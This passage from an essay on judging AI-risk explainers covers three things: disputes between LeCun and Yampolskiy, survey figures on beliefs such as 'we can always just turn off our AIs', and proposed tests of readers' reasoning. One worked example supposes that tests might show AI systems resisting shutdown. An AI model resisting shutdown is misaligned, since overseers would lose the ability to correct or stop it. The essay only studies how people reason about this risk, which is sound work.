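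| Superintelligence will arrive gradually (LeCun) | Forecast | Give reasons and current evidence, but not settle it |
| Good AI systems could be used against rogue ones (LeCun) | Causal | Report experiments on today's systems, which may not carry over |

The factual premises are the easiest to settle, but settling them would barely affect the dispute. LeCun could be proved wrong about bioweapons and still think superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for people to add safeguards. Truong and colleagues find that four of the pair's seven disagreements follow from that forecast.

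An entry could help more with the definition. A risk can be "manageable" even when safety is "impossible to guarantee". Nobody can guarantee that no airliner will ever crash, yet we manage the risk and keep flying. LeCun could accept that a guarantee is impossible without changing his conclusion. Yampolskiy would presumably answer that we learn from air crashes, whereas extinction allows no second attempt. The two could then argue about how much risk remains and how much is worth accepting. An entry could state both questions clearly without answering them, since the first depends on causes and forecasts and the second is partly a value judgement.

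People who disagree about the size of the risk may still agree on what to do. One sceptic in the 2023 forecasting project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. An entry that persuaded either of them to raise their estimate might not change which policies they would support.

### Experts who share the objections

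When Isaak calls a claim about thermodynamics mistaken, almost every physicist agrees with him. The writers of AI risk FAQs have no such consensus behind them. The large survey of AI researchers, with its median of 5%, found wide disagreement about the size of the risk, and Field's smaller one shows that many experts hold the very objections that the FAQs set out to answer:

| Statement | Experts who agreed |
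|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

Only about 10% of the people Field invited replied, so the percentages may not represent experts in general. But more than a third of the experts who answered hold something close to the engineer's view, which makes it hard to call that view a myth. Calling it a myth assumes the conclusion that the entry is supposed to argue for.

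Field thinks some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If he is right, a good entry could change minds by supplying what people have missed. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to study such things, which would produce the same pattern. The superforecasters in the 2023 project also read and argued for a median of 80 hours without becoming much more worried, so unfamiliarity may explain some scepticism, but not that of the best-informed sceptics.

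Without an agreed answer key, a discernment score measures how far a reader agrees with whoever marks the test. Suppose that, after someone reads an entry, her agreement with "Advanced AI will resist being switched off" rises from 3 to 4 and her agreement with "People will always be able to switch AI off" falls from 4 to 3. If a campaign group marks the first statement true and the second false, her discernment has risen from −1 to +1. If a sceptic marks them the other way round, the same answers show a fall from +1 to −1.

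This difficulty doesn't apply to every objection, because some rest on errors that anyone can check. The forum sceptic was wrong that AI systems can perform only one task, and it is also false that no AI experts take catastrophe seriously. Hoes and Gilardi tested one premise of the distraction objection, and Swoboda and colleagues had already checked others. An entry can correct errors like these without assuming anything about extinction.

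People who worry about AI make checkable errors too. For example, the claim that most AI researchers expect extinction is wrong by a wide margin. A fair test of discernment would include errors from both sides. Sceptics and worried experts could write it together, keeping only the statements that both groups agree are true or agree are false. The test would be short, but a higher score would be evidence that people had become better at telling true claims from false ones.

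Entries could also describe the disagreement better than a single percentage does. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die when you know only that between one and four of its sides have a star. The chance of rolling a star is then at least one in six and at most four in six. An entry on AI could likewise separate what researchers have demonstrated from what they can't rule out. A sceptic and a worried reader might agree on both and disagree only about where the truth lies between those two limits.

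### Stating the other side's case

A better test of understanding is to ask readers to describe the opposing view in terms that the people who hold it would accept. This test doesn't require deciding who is right about AI risk, since sceptics and believers can both pass.

Researchers could randomly give some people an entry and others an unrelated page, then ask everyone to write a paragraph making the best case for the side they disagree with. People on that side would judge the paragraphs, mixed in with some written by their own allies, without knowing who wrote which. The allies' paragraphs are necessary because people sometimes reject even their own side's wording. Suppose, to invent some figures, that sceptics accept 80% of the paragraphs by fellow sceptics, 40% of those by worried people who read the entry, and 30% of those by worried people who read the unrelated page. The entry has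 then closed this much of the gap:

(40 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.2

Someone could pass the test by learning the right vocabulary, so the judges should also ask a follow-up question. The sceptics in the 2023 project might have done well on the paragraph and then struggled when someone asked what the worried group considered its main point.

Researchers could also ask readers what evidence would change their minds, and by how much. This can reveal muddled thinking on either side. For example, a reader might put the risk at 10%, and say that there is an even chance that tests will soon show AI systems resisting shutdown. If they do, she'll go up to 30%, and if they don't, she'll stay at 10%. But then:

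0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

Her answers are inconsistent. Either her estimate should already be 20%, or good test results should reassure her more than she says, or bad ones should alarm her less. If people who had read an entry made this mistake less often than people who hadn't, the entry would have improved their reasoning, whatever they went on to believe about AI.
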